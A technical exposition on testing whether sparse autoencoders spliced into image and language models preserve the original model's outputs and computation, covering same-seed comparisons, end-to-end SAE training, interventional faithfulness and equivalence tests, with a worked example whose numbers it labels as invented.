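The formula leaves much unexplained. Wang and colleagues developed a theory of how linear denoisers trained on separate datasets should differ, and used it to predict which seeds would make deep networks disagree most. Over 1,000 seeds, the rank correlation between predicted and observed disagreement was 0.33, and the disagreements were much larger than the theory predicted.

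### Where agreement breaks down

Two nearly identical denoisers can give completely different images for some seeds. Suppose the data consist of two numbers, $-1$ and $+1$. One model has learned that they are equally common, and the other that $+1$ occurs 51 per cent of the time. A deterministic sampler's paths cannot cross on a line, so the outputs keep the order of the seeds. The first model sends the lowest 50 per cent of seeds to $-1$, and the second sends only the lowest 49 per cent there. The models therefore give opposite outputs for 1 per cent of seeds and agree exactly on the rest.

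The two faces whose paths separated halfway may be an example of this. An average distance would not distinguish a few images changing completely from every image changing slightly, so it is useful to report the share of seeds whose image changes substantially, as the reproducibility score does.

Agreement can also fail when the sampler leaves its usual states. Zhang and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 models for inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image and an extra term steers the sampler toward the known part. U-nets still agreed with other U-nets, and transformers with transformers, but agreement between the two families dropped markedly. The researchers suggest that the steered sampler may visit states unlike the training data, where nothing forces the networks to agree. They also suggest that the derivatives of the networks' outputs, which the steering term uses,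 may differ even where the outputs are close.

### GANs and the meaning of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues found little same-seed agreement between generative adversarial networks (GANs) or between variational autoencoders, two older types of generator that map noise to an image in a single pass. They took this as a sign that these models fail to capture the data distribution.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Like the student with rotated noise described earlier, a GAN can match the distribution perfectly with any rotation of its seeds, and a training loss that only compares sets of images doesn't favor any one rotation. Wang and colleagues say this is why separately trained GANs need not agree. GANs do often miss parts of the data distribution, but showing this requires comparing distributions.

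### What agreement shows about the inside of a network

If two diffusion models give the same image for almost every seed, their denoisers probably compute nearly the same function on the states the sampler visits. The matching images don't show how each model computes it. A U-net builds its prediction mainly from convolutions over neighbouring pixels, while a transformer uses attention to combine information from distant patches. The two might still share features, but finding out would require comparing their activations.

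The Gaussian formula produces faces that resemble those of a trained U-net with the same seed, even though it consists of only one matrix multiplication and one addition, with no layers and no features for eyes or hair. Rough agreement in layout and shading is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of the U-net's internals, at least for small images of aligned faces.

Some descriptions do carry over between models that agree, because they concern the function and not the layers. Kadkhodaie and colleagues analysed how a denoiser responds to small changes in its input. Their networks have no additive constants, so the output for a noisy image $y$ can be written as

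$$f(y)=\sum_k\lambda_k(y)\,\langle y,e_k(y)\rangle\,e_k(y),$$

where $e_k$ are the eigenvectors of the matrix of derivatives, assumed symmetric, and $\lambda_k$ the corresponding eigenvalues. The denoiser keeps the patterns with large $\lambda_k$ and suppresses the rest. For faces, the patterns it keeps are waves that follow the contours and fill the smooth regions. If two networks compute exactly the same function, they have the same derivatives and so the same patterns, even if their layers have nothing in common. An SAE feature, by contrast, describes an activation at one particular layer, and another network with the same function may have no counterpart to it.

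### Agreement between a model and its spliced version

A match between an original model and its spliced version is more informative than a match between strangers, because all the other weights stay the same. Let $B$ be the part of the network after the splice and $r$ the information that bypasses it. If the prediction hardly changes at any step, then

$$B(\hat h,r)\approx B(h,r)$$

on the states that the sampler visits. The later layers were trained to read $h$, and they have found what they need in $\hat h$. A separately trained network faces no such constraint, since its own later layers can read any code that its earlier layers happen to produce.

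The match doesn't show where the information in $\hat h$ came from. Suppose a layer records the breed of a dog twice, in coordinates $a$ and $b$, both of which are $+1$ for a terrier and $-1$ for a spaniel. The original model's later layers use only $a$, but the SAE's encoder reads the breed from $b$, and its decoder writes the result into both coordinates. On ordinary images $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so the reconstruction is perfect and each seed gives the same picture as it does in the original model.

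The difference appears if we change $a$ to $-1$ and leave $b$ at $+1$ before the activation enters the encoder. The original model then draws a spaniel, while the spliced model restores $a$ to $+1$ and draws a terrier. The SAE has made the image depend on information that the original model did not use. Neither explained variance nor any number of ordinary same-seed comparisons would reveal this dependence.

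The inpainting results give researchers reason to look for such failures in practice. They could run the original and spliced models on the same inpainting tasks, or apply the same edit to activations before the splice, and check whether the two models still agree. If they agree only in ordinary sampling, the reconstruction is adequate for those images but does not respond to changes as the original activation does.

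A match also cannot identify the right dictionary. Suppose the reconstruction is $\hat h=3f_1+f_2$. With the directions $g_1=f_1+f_2$ and $g_2=f_1-f_2$, the same vector is

$$\hat h=2g_1+g_2 .$$

Both versions use two features and pass the same numbers to the next layer, so every image is the same. If $f_1$ stands for terriers and $f_2$ for lawns, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are mixtures that would be harder to name. Across many images, sparsity may favour the first pair, since a terrier on a beach would need only $f_1$ but both $g_1$ and $g_2$. But the evidence from sparsity comes from the activations, not from the match between outputs.

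A separately trained model can also serve as a baseline for an SAE splice. One can train a second model on other data from the same source and measure its same-seed distance from the original. If the spliced model is farther from the original than the second model is, the splice has changed the output more than complete retraining did. The spliced model must be closer than the second model if the SAE is to capture anything specific to the original. However, retraining a large text-to-image model would take too much compute for most researchers.

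### Changing every path without changing the distribution

A splice can also fail to reproduce individual images while leaving the distribution intact. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of the sampler's states at time $t$, and $v$ the velocity that moves them. The continuity equation describes how the distribution changes:

$$\partial_t p_t+\mathrm{div}(p_t v)=0 .$$

The divergence measures the net flow of probability out of each small region. If a splice changes the velocity to $v+u$, and

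$$\mathrm{div}(p_t u)=0$$

at all times, the extra motion brings as much probability into each region as it takes out. Under suitable smoothness conditions, every intermediate distribution $p_t$ then stays the same, as *Finite-Step Geometry of Marginal-Preserving Velocity Fields in Generative Flows* (2026) explains. But the individual paths change wherever $u$ is not zero.

*Density-Level Backward Error for Low-NFE Generative Flows* (2026) gives an equivalent condition. For every smooth test function $\varphi$,

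$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\langle u(x),\nabla\varphi(x)\rangle=0 .$$

The left side is the rate at which $u$ changes the average of $\varphi$. For example, if $\varphi$ measures the brightness of an image, $u$ may brighten some images and darken others, but the average brightness stays the same. In one dimension, $u$ would have to be zero everywhere because probability has no way to circulate, but in two or more dimensions many nonzero choices of $u$ are possible.

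The rotation example is one of them. The original model returns its seed unchanged, so its velocity is zero and $p_t$ is always the round Gaussian cloud. A rotation by 90 degrees over one unit of time adds the velocity

$$u(x_1,x_2)=\frac{\pi}{2}\,(-x_2,\,x_1).$$

This field is perpendicular to the line from the centre and follows circles of constant density. It has zero divergence and never moves a point to a region of higher or lower density, so $\mathrm{div}(p_t u)=0$. The rate of rotation could also depend on the distance from the centre, which would twist the cloud into a spiral pattern of paths without changing its distribution. *Gaussian Flow Dynamics* (2026) describes such position-dependent fields more generally and notes that they change the joint distribution of states at different times.

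The splice in this example changes the function at every step. The original velocity is zero, and the splice's mean squared effect on it is $(\pi/2)^2\times2\approx4.9$. No test on the set of outputs can detect this change, but a researcher can detect it by keeping each output paired with its seed, or by giving both models the same intermediate state and comparing their predictions.

The denoising loss can detect it too. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) proves that any learned score $s_\theta$, under mild conditions, splits uniquely into a gradient $\nabla\phi$ and a remainder $\rho$ with $\mathrm{div}(p_t\rho)=0$. The two parts are orthogonal on average, and the true score $s$ is itself a gradient, so

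$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s_\theta-s\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\phi-s\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\rho\rVert^2 .$$

Training therefore penalizes the remainder even though it would not affect the distribution. This helps explain why separately trained diffusion models do not end up as rotated versions of one another, as GANs can. For the same reason, a splice that adds such a remainder to an ideal model will raise the denoising loss without changing the distribution of images.

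These results hold for exact continuous motion, whereas real samplers take finite steps. In the rotation example, a simple sampler moves each point in a straight line along the tangent to its circle, which takes it slightly farther from the centre. With $n$ equal steps, the standard deviation of the cloud grows by a factor of

$$\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{4n^2}\Big)^{n/2}.$$

This is 1.02 for 50 steps but 1.33 for four, so a test on the outputs could detect the rotation in a four-step generator.

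A real splice is unlikely to satisfy $\mathrm{div}(p_t u)=0$ exactly, since SAE training doesn't optimize for it. But the condition is stricter than necessary if only the finished images matter. A splice could shift all the states in the first half of sampling and shift them back in the second, which would change the intermediate distributions but not the final one. To assess how a particular splice affects the distribution, one can estimate $\mathbb{E}\langle u,\nabla\varphi\rangle$ along the original model's paths for a few properties, such as a classifier's score for terriers. If these averages are near zero while $u$ is large, the splice has mostly changed which seed gives which image, at least with respect to those properties. Such an SAE may preserve how often terriers appear, but it does not reproduce the original model's computation at each step.

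## Language models: matching outputs by a different internal route

A spliced model may match the original model's outputs even if its later layers no longer compute the same things. One way to check is to train an SAE only to preserve the outputs, then examine the activations after the splice. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*.

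Most of the evidence on this question comes from text models. The closest equivalent for images is *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaced all 32 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of FLUX.1-schnell with sparse approximations, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. The altered model's images kept the original composition, object placement and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The experiment did not compare training objectives, so whether image and audio generators behave as GPT-2 does is still unknown.

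### Three training objectives

Braun and colleagues spliced their SAEs into the residual stream before layer 6, where each activation $h$ has 768 entries. The dictionary had 46,080 features, and GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed. Let $s$ be the feature strengths, $p$ and $\hat p$ the next-token distributions of the original and spliced models, and $h^{(k)}$ and $\hat h^{(k)}$ their activations at a later layer $k$. The three losses were

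$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{activation}}&=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\phi\lVert s\rVert_1,\\
L_{\text{output}}&=\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,p)+\phi\lVert s\rVert_1,\\
L_{\text{output+later}}&=\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,p)+\phi\lVert s\rVert_1+\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert\hat h^{(k)}-h^{(k)}\rVert^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $l$ is the layer of the splice, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ are weights. The term with $\phi$ keeps the number of active features low. Only the activation loss penalizes differences between $\hat h$ and $h$ at the splice.

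Braun and colleagues compared one SAE of each type, choosing SAEs that raise next-token loss by similar amounts. The original model's loss is 3.139. The last column gives the average length of $\hat h$ divided by that of $h$, excluding the first token of each text.

| Trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
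| Outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The SAE trained on outputs alone does as well as the one trained on activations with 40 per cent as many active features. When the number of active features is equal, the SAE trained on outputs alone and the one trained on outputs and later activations each raise the loss by less than 45 per cent as much as the activation-trained SAE. They can be sparser because they may ignore variation that GPT-2 doesn't use. Before layer 10, for example, the direction of greatest variance hardly affects the output after the first token. When Braun and colleagues replaced an activation's component in that direction with its value from another text, the output's KL divergence from the original was only 0.01. The activation-trained SAE reproduced the component faithfully and had a cluster of 593 features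 pointing away from that direction. The SAE trained on outputs and later activations reproduced it poorly and had two features in the same cluster.

### How far the later activations drift

At every layer after the splice, the SAE trained on outputs alone left the activations much farther from the original model's than the other two SAEs did. Braun and colleagues plot these errors but do not list the values. The relative lengths in the table give some idea of the size of the change at the splice itself, where the reconstruction was less than a third as long as the original activations. The corresponding SAE's reconstruction at layer 10 was only 15 per cent as long.

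GPT-2 can tolerate this partly because it rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it. But later layers add their updates to the unscaled vector. If $h$ has length 10 and the next layers add an update of length 3 at right angles to it, the sum points 17 degrees away from $h$. If $\hat h$ has the same direction but length 3.1, adding the same update gives a sum that points 44 degrees away. Rescaling the activations before comparing them reduced the measured drift a good deal, but the SAE trained on outputs alone still did worst.

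Braun and colleagues added the third objective because of this drift. An SAE trained only to match outputs might learn a feature that triggers an operation in a later layer that the original model doesn't use for that text, or uses for something else. The extra term penalizes this. With it, the errors in later layers were almost the same as those of the activation-trained SAE, while the number of active features stayed low. The output-trained types took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary SAEs.

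SAEs trained on outputs alone learned quite different features when the random seed changed, whereas the other two types learned similar features from different seeds. Many sets of features can therefore give GPT-2 nearly the same output distribution.

An image generator would allow the same check. If the original and spliced models make nearly the same picture from the same seed, a researcher can compare the activations of their later blocks position by position. If the pictures have diverged, that alone would make the activations differ, so the researcher should first give both models the same intermediate state.

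### A short fine-tune on outputs

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduced the cost by training on activations first and adding the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ changes with every batch to keep the two terms equal in size. This removed 20 to 50 per cent of the rise in next-token loss. A correction to the SAE's weights of rank 2, which is about as simple as a correction can be, gave more than half of the improvement. Much of the damage from an ordinary splice may thus come from a simple systematic error and not from a long list of missing features.

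When Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs on KL divergence alone, the next-token loss was practically the same, but the SAEs reconstructed activations much less accurately. He also found that SAEs trained on outputs from the start matched the others on loss but scored lower on several benchmarks. One of these, RAVEL, checks whether editing features can change one attribute of a city, such as its location, without changing another, such as its language.

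Braun and colleagues found no loss of interpretability, but they measured it by asking a language model to describe each feature and predict when it would be active. A feature can be easy to describe and still work poorly for editing the model. Karvonen adds that the benchmarks may favour tidy features over those the model uses, so a lower score does not prove that the features explain the model less well.

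*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports another case in which the method that better matched the model's outputs matched its activations less well. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to produce a layer's output from its input. The paper's alternative keeps a small share of the MLP's own neurons and trains one linear map to correct their output. In the text model Gemma 3 4B, this alternative gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a substantially higher reconstruction error. Adding further terms lowered the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence.

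### Random errors of the same size

To judge how bad a given rise in KL divergence is, Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared the SAE's error with a random one. For each activation $h$ in GPT-2 small, he drew a random vector at the same distance from $h$ as the reconstruction $\hat h$, and measured how much each substitute changed the next-token probabilities. He used 2 million tokens of text, making the substitution at one layer at a time.

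In the residual stream, the SAE reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vector. For SAEs on the output of attention layers, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Shrinkage did not cause the gap in the residual stream, since giving $h$ the length of $\hat h$ without changing its direction had almost no effect. The gap also did not depend on errors building up across a text, because it stayed above a factor of two when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. The gap varied a lot from token to token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random vector, and many others did far more.

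Readers of the post disagreed about what this meant. One suggested that it might count in the SAE's favour, because later layers may respond only to certain directions and ignore small changes along them. A random vector would cause a small change along each of these directions, which the model would filter out, while an error aligned with a few real features could cause some changes too large to be filtered out. Gurnee replied that nearly every SAE error would then be among the most damaging, which his data did not show. Others thought the SAE might miss whole features, or that the random vector was an unfair comparison.

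Gurnee had raised the last possibility himself, and a short calculation shows how much it could explain. For a small error $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top F\varepsilon ,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) records how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Suppose that activations vary in only $k$ of $d$ dimensions and that the model ignores the others. A random vector spreads its squared length over all $d$, so only a share $k/d$ of it has any effect. An SAE error confined to the $k$ dimensions does $d/k$ times as much damage on average, even if it is random within them. Gurnee's example, with 500 of 1,000 dimensions in use, gives a ratio of 2. A ratio of 4.5 would require the model to use only 22 per cent of the dimensions.

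In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this with a better control. Their random error was the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real ones, so it varied most in the directions where real activations do. These errors generally caused a KL divergence much closer to the SAE's. At layer 6 the two were nearly the same for most of the SAEs, though other layers differed. Much of Gurnee's gap therefore seems to come from his choice of random vector.

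### The same control for an image or audio generator

The control transfers easily to same-seed comparisons. One generates each output three times from the same seed: with the original model, with the splice, and with a random error of the same length in place of the SAE's. The useful number is the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,d(\text{original},\,\text{spliced})}{\mathbb{E}\,d(\text{original},\,\text{random error})}.$$

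If $\rho$ is near 1, any error of that size changes the output about as much, so the change reflects the generator's sensitivity. For example, if random errors with 21 per cent of the variance at down.2.1 in SDXL Turbo also gave an LPIPS of about 0.22, the block would be sensitive to errors in general. If $\rho$ is well above 1, the SAE is losing something that the model uses.

A large $\rho$ may also arise because the SAE adds things that were not there. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the SAE's error vector, and suggests that the SAE introduces some of the remaining error. A $\rho$ below 1 means that the SAE's errors lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the generator's output. Training on outputs should produce this result, so a low $\rho$ does not show that the features are the model's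 own.

Random errors need care in a sampler with many steps because independent errors partly cancel, while the errors of an SAE that drops the same detail at every step add up. Over 50 steps, with an error of one unit at each step and no amplification, the SAE's total would be 50 units and the random total about 7. The SAE would then look about seven times as harmful only because its errors were consistent. A convenient alternative is to borrow the SAE's error terms from a different prompt, step by step and position by position, and rescale them to the right length. This keeps their typical directions and their consistency over time, and removes only their link to the image being generated.

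Both distances can also reach the different-seed baseline, and $\rho$ is then close to 1 regardless of what the SAE has lost. This happens quickly with sampled tokens, so it is better to apply the control to next-token probabilities on a fixed prefix.

Computing the same ratio with a distance between distributions may give a different answer, because random errors, unlike consistent ones, largely cancel across images. An SAE that always drops a cat's whiskers might match the random errors in same-seed distance but have a much larger distributional distance.

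### From sufficiency to use

A good match after a splice shows that the reconstruction is sufficient on the inputs tested. Testing the further claim that the original model uses the features requires interventions, because that claim is about what would happen if a feature had a different value.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory of such claims that covers SAEs among other methods. In this theory, an explanation consists of a simpler causal model and a map from the network's activations to the model's variables. The explanation is faithful if changing a variable in the simpler model and making the corresponding change in the network lead to corresponding results. Large networks satisfy this only approximately, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, so in practice faithfulness is a matter of degree.

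One common test is an interchange intervention. Suppose one seed gives a terrier, another gives a spaniel, and the SAE has features for breed. The test is to run the terrier seed twice with the breed features set to their values from the spaniel run, once in the spliced model and once by applying the change to the original model's intact activation. If the original model depends on those features, both runs should give a spaniel.

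Intervening in the spliced model alone is not enough. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) sets the strongest features to zero and measures how much farther the outputs move from the original model's, to verify that the features are causally important. But it does this in the model that runs on the reconstruction, so the test shows that the spliced model depends on its features. That is expected, because the spliced model has nothing else to depend on at that layer.

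Better evidence comes from using the substitute to predict an effect and then testing for it in the original. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a text model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and uses the resulting replacement model to trace how the original reaches an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an example in which researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and put in one for California, and the original model then answered "Sacramento". A substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear in the original.

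Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the danger of matching outputs by a different route to sorting algorithms, which reach the same result in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this happening in a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps while matching the model's behaviour. For instance, if the original computes B from A and then C from B, a cross-layer transcoder can compute both B and C directly from A. The outputs agree on every ordinary input, but changing B in both models changes C only in the original.

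Agreement on one intervention may still not establish a shared internal route. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used open models to repeat an experiment on how text models plan rhymes. The intervention's effect had the same shape as in the original study, but no probe found the planned-word features that study had described at the line break. Combined interventions are even harder to predict. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B on three tasks. An SAE's reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated (between −0.11 and −0.01) with errors in predicting the sign of the effect when several features changed together.

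### Several explanations for one behaviour

Interventions rule out many explanations but may leave more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so without error. These had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, where a reading assigns a logic gate to every neuron. They then wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables did. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This second result matters more here because the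 explanations had passed the interventional test and still conflicted.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. That gives some hope for generators, which have to do many things with the same activations, but networks with two binary inputs are much simpler than an image model. A spliced generator also keeps all its other weights, which rules out many alternatives that an exhaustive search would count.

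An SAE's dictionary can also vary without much loss of performance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder frozen at random values. When spliced in, they did only modestly worse than fully trained SAEs on next-token loss and KL divergence. SAEs whose decoders could move slightly from their random starting point matched fully trained ones and sometimes did better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose true features are known. An SAE reconstructed the model's activations with only 3.8 per cent normalized squared error, but the average cosine similarity between its decoder directions and the true ones was 0.465.

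### Is a sparse, sufficient account enough?

One can reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If about thirty features per token preserve nearly everything GPT-2 predicts, that is worth knowing whether or not GPT-2 uses those features in its own computation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view like this, in which an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the model. Braun and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance.

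The reply is right about one kind of claim, that some short description exists, such as "a few dozen numbers per token are enough at this layer." A single working SAE proves such a claim, and a second SAE with different features doesn't weaken the proof. This can also help show where a computation happens. If ten features, only one of them active at a time, reproduce every answer of a network that sorts dogs into ten breeds, then the network has determined the breed by that layer. But the features would only be names for the answers, perfectly sparse and sufficient without explaining how the network tells a terrier from a spaniel.

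The reply is weaker when the claim is about particular features, as it is whenever someone labels them. If the features found by training on outputs were the ones GPT-2 uses, moving the original activation along them should change its predictions more than moving it along ordinary SAE features does. Lee and Heimersheim tested this on three types of SAE with similar sparsity, and the features trained on outputs alone had the smallest effect. They caution that equal sparsity may not be a fair basis for comparison, and they suspect the effect is small because these features point more evenly in all directions. The result is still awkward for the pragmatic view, because the explanation was supposed to provide control, among other things.

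Sparsity does not pick out the right explanation either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring simpler explanations still left more than one, and they ask why one extra node should disqualify an entirely different explanation. For a generator, a sufficient explanation is enough if the researcher wants to compress the activations. But a researcher who wants to know what the original model will draw without the terrier feature has to remove that feature in the original model.

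## Matching the test to the claim: a worked evaluation

Researchers who insert an SAE into a generator may want to claim anything from "the pictures are still good" to "the model uses these features". Each claim needs its own comparison, with a reference value from the original model.

| Claim | What to compare | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Output quality is unharmed | Spliced outputs with real data, or people's ratings of both models' outputs | The original's score on the same measure |
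| The features suffice for the model's range of outputs | The spliced and original models' outputs for each prompt, as distributions | Two independent batches from the original |
| The features carry what produced this particular output | Outputs of both models from the same seed, with the error term removed | The original run twice on the same seeds, and on different seeds |
| The model uses these features | The effect of the same feature edit in both models | Each model's own unedited output |

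Evidence that supports one claim may not support another. For example, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the splices that lowered the loss of diffusion language models improved a quality score by changing what the model did.

### A same-seed score between a floor and a ceiling

Suppose a researcher splices an SAE into a text-to-image generator with a deterministic sampler. All the numbers in this example are invented. For each of 50 prompts, the researcher generates four runs of 100 images: the original model on seeds 1 to 100, the original again on the same seeds, the original on seeds 101 to 200, and the spliced model on seeds 1 to 100.

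The quality claim is the easiest to check. People see an original and a spliced image for the same prompt and choose the better one. They prefer the spliced image in 49 per cent of 2,000 comparisons, with a lower 95 per cent confidence limit of 47 per cent. The splice passes if the researcher decided beforehand to accept anything above 45 per cent.

For the same-seed claim, the two runs of the original on the same seeds give an average LPIPS of 0.02. This is the noise floor, which comes from rounding and similar nondeterminism. The runs on different seeds give a ceiling of 0.62. The spliced images are 0.44 from the originals with the same seeds, so the normalised score is

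$$s=\frac{D_{\text{splice}}-D_{\text{floor}}}{D_{\text{ceiling}}-D_{\text{floor}}}=\frac{0.44-0.02}{0.62-0.02}=0.70 .$$

This score is the earlier ratio to the different-seed baseline, with the noise floor subtracted from both distances. A score of 0 means the splice causes no more change than running the original again. The score can exceed 1 if the splice adds faults that the original never produces. The splice fails because its score is above the limit of 0.25 that the researcher had set in advance.

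Two controls help interpret the score. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) used both when splicing SAEs into GPT-2. An identity hook passes the activation through the splicing code unchanged, and in that experiment it reproduced GPT-2's outputs exactly. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average. If mean ablation scores 0.95 in the image generator, the SAE's 0.70 means that the features preserve something, but if mean ablation also scores 0.70, the features do no better than a constant.

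An average of 0.70 could mean that every image changes a good deal or that most images change completely. A retrieval test can help distinguish these cases. For each spliced image, the researcher finds the closest of the 100 originals for the same prompt and checks whether it has the same seed. Suppose it does in 31 per cent of cases, compared with the 1 per cent expected from guessing. One would expect this result if 30 per cent of the images survived intact and new ones replaced the rest. If every image had changed partway, the right original might still be the closest almost every time. The audio experiment by Glytsos and McFee shows that retrieval can succeed even when average similarity is low. Music they reconstructed from EnCodec's representation had an average similarity of only 0.47 to its source, but the source ranked first among 26,367 clips in 89 per cent of cases.

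### A permutation test for the distributions

The distribution-level test uses the same images. The researcher compares the spliced images from seeds 1 to 100 with the original model's images from seeds 101 to 200, so no two images share a seed. The statistic is the squared kernel distance (MMD) between the two sets for each prompt, averaged over the 50 prompts. Because it compares images within each prompt, the test would detect a substitution that swapped cats and dogs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, obtain an equivalent average for language models with a kernel that is zero whenever two outputs answer different prompts.

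A permutation test shows how large the distance would be by chance. For each prompt, the test pools the 200 images, assigns them at random to two groups of 100 and recomputes the distance. If the models have the same distribution, the real grouping is no different from a random one. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a threshold that the distance would exceed by chance in 5 per cent of cases. The method is valid for samples of any size, but Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test*, point out that it is slow for large ones, because the time for each shuffle grows with the square of the sample size. Comparing images only within a prompt limits this time by keeping the groups small.

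Gao and colleagues also compute the threshold by drawing both batches from the reference model many times. This requires more images, but it directly measures how much two batches from that model differ. In the example, the distance between the reference model's two batches, included as a check on the procedure, is 0.0002, well below the threshold.

*PT-MMD* (Potapov, Colbert and colleagues, 2019) uses a permutation test of this kind to compare generated data with real data. For a splice, the test compares the spliced model's outputs with the original model's outputs instead of real data.

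### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A test of equality can fail in both directions. Suppose the researcher runs a pilot with 20 seeds per prompt before the full experiment. These are the invented results:

| Seeds per prompt | Average squared MMD | Threshold for a difference | Difference detected? | Upper 95% limit | Below a margin of 0.0030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0020 | 0.0048 | No | 0.0072 | No |
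| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 | Yes | 0.0025 | Yes |

The pilot detects no difference only because the pilot is small, and its upper limit on the distance is more than twice the margin. The full experiment detects a difference but also shows that it is small. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give the same two reasons for not using tests of equality to show that distributions match. A failure to reject may reflect low power, and with enough data such a test will reject almost any real approximation.

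Gao and colleagues' results illustrate both problems. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, their best test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker against models running in 16-bit precision, so failing to detect that change would not have shown that the outputs followed the same distribution. Yet the same test had a more than 50 per cent chance of detecting the change in a model after 42 small steps of fine-tuning.

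Their kernel also misses some differences between models, however many samples are drawn. It counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, so the distance depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model writes "AA" or "BB" with equal probability and another writes "AB" or "BA" with equal probability, the distance is exactly zero.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the hypothesis that the distance is at least some margin $\theta$ and concludes that the models are close only if the data rule this out. Liu and Gandy construct one such test from the triangle inequality. If $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are the two samples, then

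$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\le \mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat Q,Q).$$

The outer terms are sampling errors, which we can estimate by resampling the data. If the measured distance is below $\theta$ by more than the sampling errors could explain, the true distance must also be below $\theta$. This method is conservative and needs more samples than one based on a normal approximation, but the latter can accept too many models when the margin is small.

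*Distribution closeness testing*, the subject of *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025), has a confusingly similar name and also uses a margin, but it starts from the hypothesis that the distributions are close. A small sample therefore makes a model more likely to pass.

The margin should correspond to a change that someone can picture. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the spliced model's images for a prompt came from some other prompt's distribution $R$. Its distribution would be $Q=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon R$, and

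$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R).$$

If the squared distance between different prompts is typically 0.3, the margin of 0.0030 corresponds to one misplaced image in ten. The upper limit of 0.0025 in the full experiment corresponds to 9 per cent, so the splice passes. The pilot could not have ruled out 15 per cent. Someone who considers one misplaced image in ten too many should set a smaller margin and draw more seeds. Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest margin at which the test has a given power. This tells researchers what their sample can establish, but it gives a small experiment a wide margin, regardless of how large a difference matters to the people using the result.

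### A margin fixed in advance, and what the average hid

Deshpande trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an added objective, that linear probes fitted to the reconstructions should make the same predictions as probes fitted to the original activations. In three runs, this reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent compared with ordinary SAEs, with almost the same reconstruction error. But a new probe can adapt to the reconstruction, whereas GPT-2's later layers are fixed. If the reconstruction were a rotated copy of the activations, refitted probes would work as well as the original ones, but the later layers would get an input they could not use.

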